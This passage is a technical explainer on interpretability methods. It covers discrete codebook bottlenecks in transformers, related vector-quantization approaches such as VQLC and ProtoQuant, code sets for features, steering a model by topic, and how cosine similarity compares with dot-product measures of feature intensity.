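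These findings may be compatible. Seven evenly spaced days need only seven columns, and neighbouring columns would have a cosine of about 0.62, so a search for near-duplicates would miss them. A shape that takes every intermediate value, as the orientation of a line in an image might, needs many more columns, spaced more closely.

Dalili and Mahdavi propose replacing single columns with groups of columns, where each group spans a small subspace and is active or inactive as a whole. On GPT-2 and Mistral-7B, this reduced feature splitting while matching or beating standard autoencoders with about half the training tokens. For a feature that occupies a plane, the natural measure of intensity is the length of the activation's projection onto that plane, and the angle within the plane carries the rest of the information. Tuesday and Friday could then have the same intensity even though the cosine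 between them is −0.90 when the seven days are evenly spaced on a circle.

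## How a codebook turns an activation into a few codes

Researchers usually fit a sparse autoencoder to a finished network and leave the network unchanged. Tamkin and colleagues (ICML 2024) instead make codebooks part of the network. Each codebook replaces the output of the component before it with the sum of the selected codes, so any part of the original output that those codes don't capture is lost.

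### From activation to codes

A codebook with C codes, $c_1$ to $c_C$, processes an activation vector in four steps:

1. Normalize the activation with layer norm, which subtracts the average of the vector's entries from each entry and divides the results by their standard deviation. Tamkin and colleagues found that this improved accuracy and stability.
2. Compute the cosine similarity between the normalized activation and every code.
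3. Select the k codes with the highest cosine similarity.
4. Replace the activation with the sum of those codes:

$$\hat{a} = \sum_{i \in S} c_i$$

Here S is the set of selected codes. The cosines only determine which codes are in the sum, so codes with cosines of 0.9 and 0.3 are both added at full length if they are among the top k.

The method also has no minimum similarity, so exactly k codes enter the sum even if none is close to the activation. Whether a code is active therefore depends on the other codes in the codebook as well as on the activation.

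*Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025) notes that codebooks, unlike sparse autoencoders, also have no bias terms and use the same vector to detect a feature and to represent it in the output. Changing how a code detects a feature therefore also changes what the code adds to the sum, so a codebook can't correct for overlapping features as a sparse autoencoder can with its separate encoder rows.

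### One pass with three codes

Suppose the activation is a = (3, 2), k is 2, and the codebook contains (1, 0), (0.98, 0.2) and (0, 1). We have to skip layer norm in this example because it turns every two-dimensional vector with unequal entries into (1, −1) or (−1, 1).

| Code | Cosine similarity with (3, 2) | Selected |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.83 | yes |
| (0.98, 0.2) | 0.93 | yes |
| (0, 1) | 0.55 | no |

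The output is (1, 0) + (0.98, 0.2) = (1.98, 0.2). The second entry is two thirds the size of the first in the activation but about a tenth in the output. The codebook has a code for the second axis, but the two selected codes are nearly identical, so the output loses most of the information about that axis.

Adding the second code moved the approximation's direction further from the activation's. The code (0.98, 0.2) alone has a cosine similarity of 0.93 with the activation, while the sum of the two selected codes has 0.88. The sum of (1, 0) and (0, 1) would have had 0.98.

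This happens because the method compares each code with the whole activation and ignores what the other selected codes already cover. One could instead select (0.98, 0.2) first, subtract the activation's component along it, and compare the remaining codes with what is left. The remainder is about (−0.27, 1.33), which points almost along (0, 1), so that code would be selected next. Their sum, (0.98, 1.2), has a cosine of 0.96 with the activation. But this takes k rounds of comparison instead of one.

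### Where the codebooks sit

Tamkin and colleagues give each attention head its own codebook, which acts on the head's output before a matrix projects it into the residual stream. They also put a codebook after an MLP block, just before the network adds the block's output to the stream. These codebooks restrict what each component can add to the stream without acting on the stream itself.

A list of active codes therefore may not fully describe the network's state. If only the attention heads have codebooks, the MLP blocks still add ordinary continuous vectors, and the token's initial vector is continuous too.

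*CodeUnlearn* (2024), which uses codebooks to remove knowledge from language models, instead places a single codebook after the attention layer and the residual connection, so that information can't bypass it. It also notes that when every head selects codes independently, it is hard to track which codebooks contribute to a given pattern.

### Training the codes

Tamkin and colleagues start from a pretrained model, insert the codebooks, and train the whole network further. The loss has two parts:

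$$L = L_{\text{LM}} + \lambda \, \mathrm{MSE}\big(\hat{a}, \mathrm{sg}(a)\big)$$

The first part is the ordinary language-model loss, which is low when the model gives high probability to the correct next token. The second is a reconstruction loss, the mean squared difference between the codebook's input and output. λ is 1.

The symbol sg stands for stop-gradient, which makes training treat the activation as a constant in the second term. The reconstruction loss can then move codes towards activations, but it can't change the network to move its activations towards the codes. Without this restriction, training damaged the network's capabilities.

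Training includes a reconstruction loss because cosine selection does not limit the length of a code. Tamkin and colleagues report that codes often grew during training and made it unstable. Suppose the code (0.98, 0.2) grows to ten times its length, (9.8, 2). Its cosine similarity with the activation (3, 2) is still 0.93, so the codebook still selects it, but the output is now (10.8, 2). Selection by Euclidean distance would have dropped the code, since (9.8, 2) is further from the activation than either of the other two codes. With cosine selection, the reconstruction loss rises from about 2.1 to 30.4, which strongly pushes training to shorten the code again.

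Selecting codes also creates a problem for gradient descent, which depends on how the loss responds to small changes. A small change in the activation usually leaves the same k codes selected, so the output doesn't change and the gradient with respect to the activation is zero. The standard remedy is the straight-through estimator, which *Generative Models* (2026) describes for vector-quantized autoencoders. The network computes its loss with the quantized vector, but training sends gradients back as if the original vector had passed through. In the codebook transformer, only the selected codes receive gradients, so training doesn't improve a code that the model never selects.

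In the example, the two selected codes are near-duplicates, and their sum, (1.98, 0.2), falls short of the activation by (1.02, 1.8). Both codes affect the sum equally, so the reconstruction loss gives them the same correction. A training step of size 0.1 changes them to about (1.10, 0.18) and (1.08, 0.38), which raises the cosine similarity between their sum and the activation from 0.88 to 0.94.

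The output has improved, but the difference between the two codes is unchanged. The language-model loss also gives each selected code the same gradient, since it depends only on their sum. Two codes can move apart only on activations that select one without the other, so near-duplicates that are nearly always selected together may be slow to separate.

### How much information the codes carry

A codebook can only pass on which k of its C codes it selected. Their order doesn't matter, so the number of possible messages is "C choose k", and the capacity in bits is

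$$\left\lceil \log_2 \binom{C}{k} \right\rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. Tamkin and colleagues compare codebooks of 10,000 codes with ordinary vectors:

| What the network passes on | Bits |
|---|---|
| 1 code | 14 |
| 8 codes | 91 |
| 100 codes | 804 |
| 1,024 numbers at 4 bits each | 4,096 |
| 1,024 numbers at 16 bits each | 16,384 |

In a summary of their work, Tamkin and colleagues say the bottleneck shrinks an activation's information content by a factor of more than 100. The table gives a factor of 180 for k = 8, but this compares one codebook with a vector of 1,024 numbers. Their largest language model, with 410 million parameters, has 16 attention heads in each layer, each with its own codebook. Together, a layer's heads can transmit 16 × 91 = 1,456 bits, about an eleventh of the size of the vector stored at 16 bits per number and a third of its size at 4 bits per number.

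The bottleneck is no longer tight when k is larger. Tamkin and colleagues also trained a version with codebooks on the attention heads and k = 64. By the same formula, each codebook can transmit at most 555 bits, and all the heads in a layer can together transmit at most 8,880 bits, more than twice the capacity of the 4-bit vector. The network probably uses less than this because it selects some codes far more often than others.

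### The cost in performance

Tamkin and colleagues fine-tuned the 410M model on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, with and without codebooks. They also fine-tuned a 160M model from the same family for comparison. The last column gives the number of codes a layer selects for each token.

| Model | Next-token accuracy | Codes per layer |
|---|---|---|
| 410M, no codebooks | 50.52% | none |
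| 160M, no codebooks | 46.75% | none |
| 410M, attention heads, k = 8 | 46.68% | 128 |
| 410M, attention heads, k = 64 | 48.44% | 1,024 |
| 410M, MLP blocks, k = 100 | 42.47% | 100 |
| 410M, MLP blocks in 16 groups, k = 64 | 48.46% | 1,024 |

The version with k = 8 on the attention heads, which they analyse in most detail, loses 3.84 percentage points and predicts only as well as the 160M model, which is one size smaller. If each head has 10,000 codes of 64 numbers, the default size for this model, the codebooks also add about 246 million parameters.

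Tamkin and colleagues say accuracy usually drops by less than 5%. In percentage points, this is true of every codebook version in the table except the MLP version with k = 100, which loses about 8 points. To improve the MLP version, they split each activation into 16 equal pieces and gave each piece its own codebook. Accuracy rose by 6 points, but they also used a learning rate ten times higher for these codes, and they report that the higher rate added 4 to 5 points in the grouped model. Much of the gain may therefore come from the learning rate rather than the grouping.

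The two most accurate codebook versions also select 1,024 codes per layer for every token, as many as there are dimensions in the residual stream. That is a small share of the available codes, but it is a lot to read through to explain what a layer did. At k = 8, each layer selects 128 codes per token, and all 24 layers together select 3,072.

Accuracy fell less in a one-layer model trained on simple children's stories. The fine-tuned model scored 59.27% without codebooks, 57.91% with eight codes per attention head, and 59.47% with 100 codes after the MLP block. The codebook versions have to be compared with the fine-tuned model because the original pretrained model scored only 56.22%, which would make even the eight-code version look like an improvement.

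A model with codebooks can also lose little next-token accuracy and still generate much worse sequences. Tamkin and colleagues trained small transformers to predict the output of a finite state machine, a system that moves between 100 numbered states and can reach only 10 states from any given one. With one code per codebook, on both the attention heads and the MLP blocks, next-token accuracy fell from 46.36% to 45.27%. But when the model generated its own sequences, the share of moves that the machine allows fell from 96.77% to 63.65%. They found codes for individual states in this model. The share was 96.39% with codebooks on the attention heads alone, and 95.82% with k = 128 and larger codebooks in both places.

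Codebooks also slow the model down, since each one compares its input with thousands of codes. The 410M model with codebooks ran at about a third of its original speed, or about half with a library for fast similarity search. The bottleneck also doesn't guarantee that people can understand the codes. According to a Stanford AI Lab post on the work, many codes in the larger language model look uninterpretable at a glance.

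### The retrained network is a different network

This training changes the weights, and Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that they are interpreting a new network rather than the original one. That may be fine for someone who wants a more interpretable model, but someone who wants to know how an existing model works would need separate evidence that the original has the same features. Similar accuracy isn't enough, because two networks can predict equally well and represent things differently. *Self-Ablating Transformers* (2025) objects on practical grounds that codebooks change the standard architecture substantially, which limits compatibility with existing software.

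Tamkin and colleagues also tried freezing the network and training only the codes, with codebooks on the attention heads. In the 24-layer model, evaluated on WikiText-103, accuracy was 31.22% when the codes were trained with the language-model loss and 28.35% when they were trained only to reconstruct activations. Training the network as well gave about 46%. Accuracy dropped less in the one-layer story model, where the same two methods gave 47.08% and 51.73%, compared with 57.91% when the network was also trained. They didn't tune these experiments exhaustively, so the gaps might shrink with more effort. Still, the large drop in the 24-layer model suggests that the network has to change considerably to work with the codebooks.

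### Fitting a codebook to a frozen language model

More recent methods fit a codebook to a frozen model without making every layer use it. In *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts* (VQLC), a small learned encoder transforms each token's activation at the language model's last layer. VQLC then assigns the result to the nearest of 400 codes by squared Euclidean distance, and a decoder approximately rebuilds the original activation from that code. Each token gets exactly one code, so the method sorts tokens into groups instead of describing each activation as a sum. After training, VQLC represents each concept by the average of the encoder outputs assigned to its code, together with the tokens they came from.

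VQLC updates its codes without gradients. Each code follows a running average of the encoder outputs assigned to it, which keeps it from growing much longer than those outputs. VQLC also has a commitment loss, which pulls encoder outputs towards their codes. The codebook transformer uses stop-gradient to prevent this kind of pull, which would change the language model. The pull is safe in VQLC because it changes only the encoder.

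*Vector Quantized Latent Concepts* tested whether a concept matters to a model by removing the concept's direction from the activation that the model uses to classify a text, then measuring how much the model's confidence changed. The paper compared its method, VQLC, with two ordinary clustering methods on three classification tasks and four models. VQLC's concepts produced the largest change in 5 of 6 cases for the generative models, Llama-2 and Qwen2.5, but in only 2 of 6 for the older models, BERT and RoBERTa. The largest relative gain was for Llama-2 on detecting toxic comments, where the change was 0.123, compared with 0.080 and 0.050 for the clustering methods. On most of the BERT and RoBERTa tasks, the methods were within about 0.02 of each other.

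VQLC also outperformed sparse autoencoders on this measure, but the main comparison grouped tokens by their most active latent, ignoring their other active latents, and used each group's average activation. Directly turning off a token's five most active latents changed a Qwen model's confidence on toxic comments by 0.327, slightly more than VQLC's 0.304. VQLC kept its lead on the other two tasks for that model. So its codes are good at summarizing what matters for a classification, but it is harder to conclude that they are better features than the autoencoders' latents.

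*REAL* (2025) falls between methods that assign one code to each activation and methods that sum many codes. Its encoder compresses the activation of a single attention head into a shorter vector, divides that vector into parts and assigns a code to each part. The result is a short sequence of code numbers, similar in structure to the grouped codebooks for MLP blocks.

### Fitting a codebook to a frozen image classifier

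*ProtoQuant* (Janusz, Wróbel and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to image classifiers. It freezes the part of the network that turns an image into a grid of activation vectors, one for each location, and assigns each vector to the code with the highest cosine similarity. The loss is the squared distance between the vector and its code, and it updates only the codes. This loss is close to the codebook transformer's reconstruction loss with k = 1.

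Unlike the frozen language models, these classifiers lost little accuracy. On a dataset of 200 bird species, one original network scored 88.4%. When Janusz and colleagues passed the quantized vectors to its original final layer, it scored 84.61% with 500 codes and 87.41% with 4,000. One likely reason the language models lost more is that they have more codebooks. The image classifier has one, near the end of the network, while the 410M language model has 16 in each of its 24 layers, so errors in early layers change the activations that later codebooks receive. Choosing among 200 species also tolerates more error than predicting the next token of a Wikipedia article.

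Janusz and colleagues then replace the final layer with a more interpretable one that gives each code a graded score instead of treating it as on or off. For each location in the image, the new layer computes the cosine similarity between the activation and every code, then uses a softmax function to convert the results into positive scores that add up to 1. It takes each code's highest score anywhere in the image and combines these scores using non-negative weights to choose a class. On ImageNet, a large standard image dataset, accuracy was 77.86% for a ResNet-50 network, down from 80.85% with the original layer, and 82.87% for a ConvNeXt-Large network, down from 84.14%.

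These scores are graded, but unlike a cosine similarity, each one also depends on the other codes in the codebook. The paper's formula multiplies the cosines by a setting α before the softmax, but according to its appendix, α is 0.1 and smaller values give sharper scores, which fits dividing by α instead. If we divide by 0.1, the three cosines from the earlier example, 0.83, 0.93 and 0.55, become scores of about 0.28, 0.71 and 0.02. If we then remove the near-duplicate (1, 0) from the codebook, the score of (0.98, 0.2) rises from 0.71 to 0.98, although neither the activation nor the code has changed. A code's score can therefore be low because the feature is weak or because another code represents nearly the same thing.

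The codes also don't correspond closely to parts of the birds. Janusz and colleagues took the ten image patches most similar to each code and checked how many shared the same human label, such as "wing". The average was 0.47 out of 1. When they limited each species to its ten most heavily weighted codes, accuracy on the bird dataset fell from 87.76% to 67.21%, and recovered to 86.07% only after further training. So in the frozen network, the information that identifies a species is spread over many codes.

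## When one feature takes several codes

A codebook selects codes by cosine similarity, which doesn't guarantee one code for each property that a person would recognise. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that a network may use several codes for one feature, or one code for several features. It is therefore often more natural to interpret a set of codes than a single code.

A feature can take several codes for ordinary reasons. The 410M model has 384 codebooks on its attention heads, and each selects codes for every token, whether or not another codebook has captured the same property. Garg, Yu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models* that features also persist in the residual stream from layer to layer and look duplicated when researchers study each layer separately.

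One codebook may also cover only part of a feature. In the 410M model, a code in layer 7 activates on the names of months, but its examples all have a preposition nearby, as in "in August". A month without a nearby preposition presumably activates other codes. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) describes a similar pattern in sparse autoencoders, called feature splitting. A larger autoencoder replaces one broad latent with several narrower ones that barely overlap and together cover the same inputs.

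### Defining a code set

For a network with L layers, numbered from 0, a code set F has one part for each layer:

$$F = F_0 \cup F_1 \cup \dots \cup F_{L-1}$$

The part $F_l$ contains the member codes in layer l. It may be empty, and if the layer has several codebooks, it may include codes from any of them. If $S_l(t)$ is the set of codes that the network selects in layer l at token t, the number of active members is

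$$n_l(t) = |F_l \cap S_l(t)|$$

A researcher still needs a rule for how many of the codes must be active to show that the feature is present. The right rule depends on why the feature takes several codes. If different codes cover different contexts, as with the months, one active code is enough.

That rule fails when the combination carries the meaning. Tamkin and colleagues imagine a network in which codes 1 and 2 together represent happiness, while codes 1 and 3 together represent cars. On a text about cars, code 1 is active, so a rule that needs only one member would also report happiness. Requiring every member avoids the mistake. Tamkin and colleagues doubt that networks can use very elaborate combinations, because the codebook selects each code simply by its similarity to the activation. (Instead of counting members, one can also combine their cosine similarities into a graded score.)

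### Finding the members

A researcher usually starts by collecting many passages in which a code is active, then looks for what they have in common and proposes a feature. Codes from different heads and layers that seem to represent the same feature then go into one set.

A code is often active on an unexpected word. In the one-layer story model, a code for fighting is active on "the" in a sentence about characters fighting over a thread. Tamkin and colleagues suspect that the network stores information on nearby tokens and retrieves it later through attention. A search only for codes active on words like "fight" would miss this one, so it helps to read whole passages.

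To find codes for topics, Tamkin and colleagues first kept only codes active on more than half the tokens of some passage, since a topic should last longer than a word or phrase. They then read the activating examples and selected by hand the codes that were also often active in other passages on the topic. The second step is necessary because a few codes are active extremely often, and a code active on half of all tokens would pass the first test on nearly any passage.

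Tamkin and colleagues suggest that members could also be found automatically by looking for codes that regularly activate together, but they left this to future work. Activating together would not show that codes represent one feature. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* calls units that tend to activate together a "feature family", and notes that they may represent aspects of one concept or only neighbouring concepts. *REAL* instead adds a training objective that makes a head's codes distinguish a behaviour the researcher has chosen in advance.

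### A task with known states

Tamkin and colleagues trained a small transformer on sequences from a finite state machine because they knew all the features the model should learn, which nobody does for ordinary text. The machine has 100 states, written 00 to 99, and each state has 10 equally likely next states. The model receives the states as separate digits, so 18, 00, 39 becomes 1, 8, 0, 0, 3, 9. To predict well, it has to combine two digits into a state, identify which states can follow, and convert those states back into digits.

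The model has four layers with four attention heads each, and its MLP blocks output 128 numbers, or neurons. Every head and every MLP block has a codebook of 10,000 codes and selects one code per token. Most codes were dead: the network never selected them on an evaluation set of 10,240 sequences. Training with smaller codebooks nevertheless gave lower accuracy. The number of active codes varied widely:

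| Layer | Active codes per attention head | Active codes in the MLP codebook |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 to 49 | 11 |
| 1 | 293 to 657 | 1,027 |
| 2 | 1,103 to 3,071 | 943 |
| 3 | 282 to 1,233 | 247 |

The codes in MLP layer 0 represent single digits, which explains why there are so few. In this model, each layer's attention heads and MLP block process the same input in parallel, so the first MLP block receives only the current digit, without any information from attention about the previous one.

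In MLP layers 1, 2 and 3, Tamkin and colleagues found two families of codes that matter for the task. State codes are active on the second digit of a particular state. For example, code 2543 in MLP layer 2 is active on the 0 of state 40. The Stanford AI Lab post reports that almost every state had its own code. State-plus-digit codes are active on the first digit of the next state, but only after a particular state. There are 686 possible combinations of a state and a following digit. Since there are far more states and combinations than the 128 neurons, the codebooks must separate features that the network spreads over many neurons. State codes identified states much more precisely than the best single neurons did.

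Other codes correspond less clearly to the task's states. Several attention heads have codes for states that begin with the same digit, such as 51, 52 and 53, which have nothing else in common. The network may use these codes as a step towards identifying the full state. One code in MLP layer 1 is active on a 9 that follows 4 and 8. In the sequence 04, 89 this 9 completes state 89, while in 48, 90 it begins the state after 48, so the code serves two features. The researchers could not recognise a pattern in some codes.

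### Why codes merge in later layers

Tamkin and colleagues call a code pure if it is active on only one state or one combination of state and digit. Nearly all codes in the first layer were pure, and the share fell in later layers. The first layer here presumably means the first one with state codes, since a code for a single digit is not specific to one state.

Some merging is unavoidable in the last layer, because MLP layer 3 has only 247 active codes to represent 786 cases (100 states and 686 combinations). On average, each code has to cover at least three cases.

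Tamkin and colleagues found that when two combinations of state and digit shared a code, the model's next-token distributions (the probabilities it gives to each possible next digit) were much more similar than for random pairs. For example, suppose the only successor of state 40 that begins with 5 is 59, and the only successor of state 17 that begins with 2 is 29. The next digit must be 9 after 40 and 5, and also after 17 and 2, so a layer close to the output can use the same code for both without harming the prediction.

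Such cases are common in this machine. The 100 states have 1,000 successors in total, which fall into 686 combinations of state and first digit, so at least 372 combinations contain exactly one successor. Each of these determines the next digit, and because there are only ten digits, many of them share the same one. Tamkin and colleagues suggest that later layers shift from identifying the state to forming the prediction, so a code in MLP layer 3 might represent "the next digit is 9" more than any particular state. The parts $F_l$ of a state's code set can therefore differ in how specific they are to that state, and a code in a late layer may be weak evidence for the state unless the set's codes in earlier layers are active too.

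### Swapping the codes for a state

A code can be active on the right state without the model using it. Tamkin and colleagues tested whether the model uses its codes by changing them directly. For example, when the model has just read state 40, they might replace the code selected at the second digit with one normally active for state 59, then let the model compute its prediction. If the model uses the code, it should now predict what follows 59.

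The Jensen–Shannon divergence, a distance between probability distributions, measured how far the model's prediction was from the prediction for the target state. The distance was scaled to equal 1 without a swap and averaged over 500 random state transitions. Replacing the state codes in all the MLP layers moved the prediction almost entirely to the target state. For the state-plus-digit codes, the same kind of swap made the two predictions nearly identical. Replacing the code in one MLP layer, or the codes in all the attention layers, had a much smaller effect.

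These results favour a code set over a single code. If the code in MLP layer 1 were the network's only record of the state, swapping it alone should be enough to change the prediction, since later layers would use the new code. Swapping only the code in layer 3 leaves the original contributions of layers 1 and 2 in the residual stream, where they can still affect the output. A researcher who tested each code separately might conclude that none of them matters much, even though together they nearly determine the prediction.

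Attention is still important despite the weak effect of its codes, because only attention can bring an MLP block the first digit of a state. The effect may be weak because swapping attention codes changes the information about the first digit, while the token itself still supplies the original second digit.

The experiment shows that the state codes in the MLP layers are together nearly sufficient to change the prediction, but not that every one of them is necessary. It also used the version of the model that often made invalid moves when generating sequences, and a more accurate model might divide the computation differently.

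### One code for several layers

If features repeat across layers, one could also train a single code to represent what the layers share. Garg and colleagues do this with a codebook between two layers of a frozen model. In BERT and RoBERTa, for example, their method assigns each activation from layer 8 to one code, and a decoder predicts the layer 12 activations from the codes.

Researchers tested the codes by finding the token in each text that mattered most to the model's classification and removing the direction of that token's code from the vector representing the whole text. They then measured how often a simple classifier was still correct, and repeated the test with random directions for comparison. For RoBERTa on film reviews, removing the code's direction reduced accuracy by 93%, to about 6%. Random guessing between positive and negative would score about 50%, so the removal reversed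 most of the classifier's decisions rather than only erasing information.

Spanning two layers seems to help somewhat. The cross-layer codes reduced accuracy more than single-layer codes in 9 of 12 combinations of model and dataset, but in five of those nine the difference was under two percentage points. In the film-review example, the single-layer version also reduced accuracy to about 6%. The codes don't carry all the information between the two layers, because the decoder can also use the lower layer's unquantized vectors. For a model with codebooks in every layer, a code set is still the more direct description because it includes the codes each layer actually uses.

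### Steering a language model by topic

Tamkin and colleagues also tested code sets in the 410M model with eight codes per attention head. They found code sets for four topics and activated them on every token of the prompt and the generated text.

They tried two kinds of replacement. In the gentler one, each topic code replaced the active code least similar to the activation in its codebook. If a codebook had several topic codes, each replaced a different active code. In the stronger one, a single topic code replaced all eight active codes in its codebook, so the codebook's output was eight copies of that code. The table gives the share of generated texts that mentioned the topic:

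| Topic | No steering | Each topic code used once | All eight codes replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video games | 2.5% | 55.0% (18 codes) | 75.0% (4 codebooks) |
| Football | 7.5% | 47.5% (18 codes) | 95.0% (8 codebooks) |
| Films | 27.5% | 42.5% (12 codes) | 90.0% (5 codebooks) |
| Songs | 20.0% | 32.5% (17 codes) | 85.0% (11 codebooks) |

The football set has 18 codes in 8 of the model's 384 codebooks. Even the stronger replacement changed only 64 of the 3,072 codes that the network selects for each token, about 2%, but nearly every text mentioned football. The topic often appeared several words into the text, at a point where it made sense. In one example, the model continued a prompt about how a war was fought with a description of a video game.

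The 95% result is weaker evidence about normal operation than the 47.5% result, because a codebook normally selects eight different codes, never the same one eight times. Replacing all eight also removes what the other codes contributed, so the increase could come from the topic code's greater strength, the loss of competing information, or both.

The gentler results are less certain for some topics. All the percentages are multiples of 2.5, which suggests 40 texts per condition. If so, the count rose from 3 texts to 19 for football, from 11 to 17 for films, and from 8 to 13 for songs. The football increase is hard to attribute to chance, but the other two could easily be random variation.

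The count of mentions was also crude. Tamkin and colleagues used keyword lists, so a text counted as being about football if it contained a word such as "goal", "player" or "league". The only keyword for video games was "game", which would also match a report of a football match. The measure shows that the vocabulary changed, but not that the text was coherent or stayed on topic.

Steering also worked in the one-layer story model. Using each topic code once raised mentions of dragons from 2.5% to 65% and mentions of flowers from 0% to 90%, although the researchers note that the stories were often incoherent. The published version of the work by Tamkin and colleagues also reports steering the gender of pronouns. These are small models from 2023, and the researchers chose the codes by hand because they looked clear. The results show that some code sets have the expected effect, but they don't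 measure what share of a model's features one could find and control this way.

### Guarding against an arbitrary set

A researcher can easily build a code set that fits a given list of examples but represents nothing. For any ten tokens from the 410M model, however unrelated, the researcher can choose one active code from each. If one active member is enough for a match, the resulting set matches all ten tokens. Single codes can also fit by luck, because the model has 3.84 million of them. If five passages are about football and five are about other subjects, and each code has a 50% chance of being active on each passage, about 3,750 codes would match the labels perfectly. Most real codes are active far less often, so fewer would match by luck, but a search for codes that match the labels would still select those that did.

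Most of these matches fail on held-out examples, which the researcher did not use to choose the codes. Of the 3,750 codes that matched by chance, only about four would also match ten new passages with the same balance of topics. The researcher has to fix both the members of the set and the matching rule before looking at the new passages, or those passages become part of the search. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) addresses the same problem for sparse-autoencoder latents with a statistical method called knockoffs, which compares each candidate with an artificial counterpart that has similar statistics but no real connection to the outcome.

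The held-out examples should also include new contexts, because the active units can change even when the feature is still present. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) studied this with sparse autoencoders in *Beyond a Bag of Features*. They recorded which latents were active on a noun such as "shovel" in a short sentence, then checked the same noun again after adding up to five compatible adjectives, such as "yellow". Typically, between 20% and 60% of the original latents became inactive, and the loss grew with more adjectives.

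In the middle layers, about 60% of these lost latents had been active earlier in the network, usually on the noun. Bolik and colleagues found this by applying a later layer's autoencoder to the activations of earlier layers, so the figure depends on how well the autoencoder works on those activations. The finding is still a reason to include codes from several layers in a set, since an early-layer code may be active when the later ones are not.

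Some of a feature's codes can also become inactive because another feature appears. Bolik and colleagues note that when the number of active units is fixed, as in a TopK autoencoder, a new unit can become active only if another becomes inactive. The same is true of a codebook. If "yellow" activates two new codes, two of the codes that were active for "shovel" must become inactive, even if the network still represents the shovel. A rule that requires all of a feature's codes to be active will therefore miss some cases where the feature is present.

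A set of codes can match a feature on every held-out example and still have no effect on the model's output, so the set should also be tested by intervention. Swapping or activating the whole set should change the output in the predicted way, and changing an equal number of randomly chosen codes in the same codebooks should not. The intervention is also worth repeating with each code left out in turn. If the effect stays the same without a code, the test doesn't justify keeping that code in the set, although the code may still duplicate information that other members carry.

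## What cosine similarity measures and what it leaves out

Researchers can count how many codes in a set are active, but that count doesn't measure how strongly the activation expresses the feature. Cosine similarity is an obvious candidate for a graded measure because the codebook already computes it for every code. Tamkin and colleagues use it only to select codes. Whether the cosine also measures the feature's intensity depends on what makes it rise and fall.

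### Three readings of one activation

For an activation x and a feature direction d, the three usual readings are the dot product, the cosine and the sparse autoencoder's coefficient:

$$x \cdot d, \qquad \frac{x \cdot d}{\|x\|\,\|d\|}, \qquad \mathrm{ReLU}(w \cdot x + b)$$

The first two use the direction itself, while the coefficient uses the latent's encoder row w and bias b. (A cosine between two decoder columns involves no activation and says nothing about intensity.)

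Here are the three readings for the direction (1, 0), with the encoder row (1, −0.75) from the earlier example and a bias of −1:

| Activation | Dot product | Cosine | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | 3 | 0.6 | 0 |
| (6, 8) | 6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| (5, 4) | 5 | 0.78 | 1 |
| (10, 8) | 10 | 0.78 | 3 |

Doubling (5, 4) triples its coefficient, because the bias doesn't double with the activation. In the first two rows, the latent is inactive even though the cosine is 0.6. An absent feature can have a positive cosine when its direction overlaps with that of a present feature.

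Other changes also affect the readings differently:

| Change | Dot product | Cosine | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double the length of d | Doubles | Same | Same, if the encoder stays fixed |
| Lengthen x with content at right angles to d | Same | Moves towards 0 | Depends on the encoder row |
| Add one fixed vector to every activation | Shifts by a constant | Changes unevenly | The bias can cancel the shift |

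Researchers often measure a feature's strength with the dot product. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) defines a direction's response to an image as a dot product, and scores the direction's interpretability by how similar the five images with the strongest responses are to each other. An image with a long activation vector can be among those five without being especially well aligned with the direction.

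*Concept Boundary Vectors* (Walker, 2024) describes a method that passes the dot product through a sigmoid, a function that converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. For the direction (1, 0), the activation (3, 4) gets 0.95 and (6, 8) gets 0.998. Both count as containing the concept because their values are above the cutoff of 0.5, which happens whenever the dot product, and therefore the cosine, is positive. An activation's length affects the confidence but not the yes-or-no answer.

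### The case for ignoring length

The rescaling that most transformers apply before each block is often RMSNorm:

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(x) = \sqrt{d}\,\frac{x}{\|x\|} \odot g$$

Here d is the number of dimensions, g is a learned list of gains, and ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. With all gains at 1, (3, 4) and (6, 8) both become (0.85, 1.13), so the next block receives the same input. The two vectors also have the same cosine with any given direction, so the cosine reflects the block's input better than the dot product does. The match is imperfect because the plain cosine leaves out the gains, which Naihin and Stambler suggest including in future work.

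Their experiments support the general point. Swapping the directions of activations between random pairs of tokens changed the model's output distribution, measured by KL divergence, 219 times as much as swapping their lengths.

They also trained sparse autoencoders that learned the exponent, where 0 gives cosine similarity and 1 gives the dot product. In layer 18 of Qwen3-8B, a language model from Alibaba, a single shared exponent settled at about 0.26, much closer to cosine. When each latent had its own exponent, the average was about 0.08 and none exceeded 0.5. All the exponents started at 0, so the low values may partly reflect the starting point.

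The separate exponents helped most clearly in a test of how accurately the single best latent predicts a labelled concept. Average accuracy over eight datasets rose from 66.7% with the dot product to 81.3% with the separate exponents, while the reconstructions stayed equally good. Many latents in the dot-product dictionary seemed to detect vector length. Among the dot-product latents with no counterpart in the cosine dictionary, 86% of activations fell on the quarter of tokens with the longest vectors.

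Cosine similarity's advantage doesn't extend to interpretability, since a language model judged about 20% of latents interpretable in every version. The dot product did better on sentiment by 3.5 percentage points, and cosine similarity lost its advantage in the deep layers of models that use LayerNorm instead of RMSNorm. Vector length may carry useful information in those cases.

An activation's length also affects how much a later addition to the residual stream changes its direction. Suppose a block adds (2, 0) to both (3, 4) and (6, 8), which each have a cosine of 0.6 with (1, 0). The results are (5, 4) and (8, 8), whose cosines with (1, 0) are 0.78 and 0.71, so the shorter activation turned further.

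Cosine similarity also leaves out the activation's length, which an autoencoder needs to reconstruct it. In layer 27 of Qwen3-8B, activations have an average length of about 407. If every coefficient is a cosine, every column has length 1 and about 80 latents are active, the weighted sum of the columns has a length of at most about 80. Naihin and Stambler's first pure-cosine version explained 0.9% of the variance, and 97% of its latents were dead. A version that rescaled each reconstruction to the length of the original activation explained about 55% and had no dead latents. The cosines were evidently good enough to reconstruct the direction once the length was supplied separately. Researchers who report cosines can also report the activation's length.

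### Dilution

A cosine can fall because the feature got weaker or because the rest of the activation got stronger. If an activation has an amount s along a feature direction of length 1, and everything else in it has length r and is at right angles to that direction, then

$$\cos = \frac{s}{\sqrt{s^2 + r^2}}$$

Compare three activations against (1, 0):

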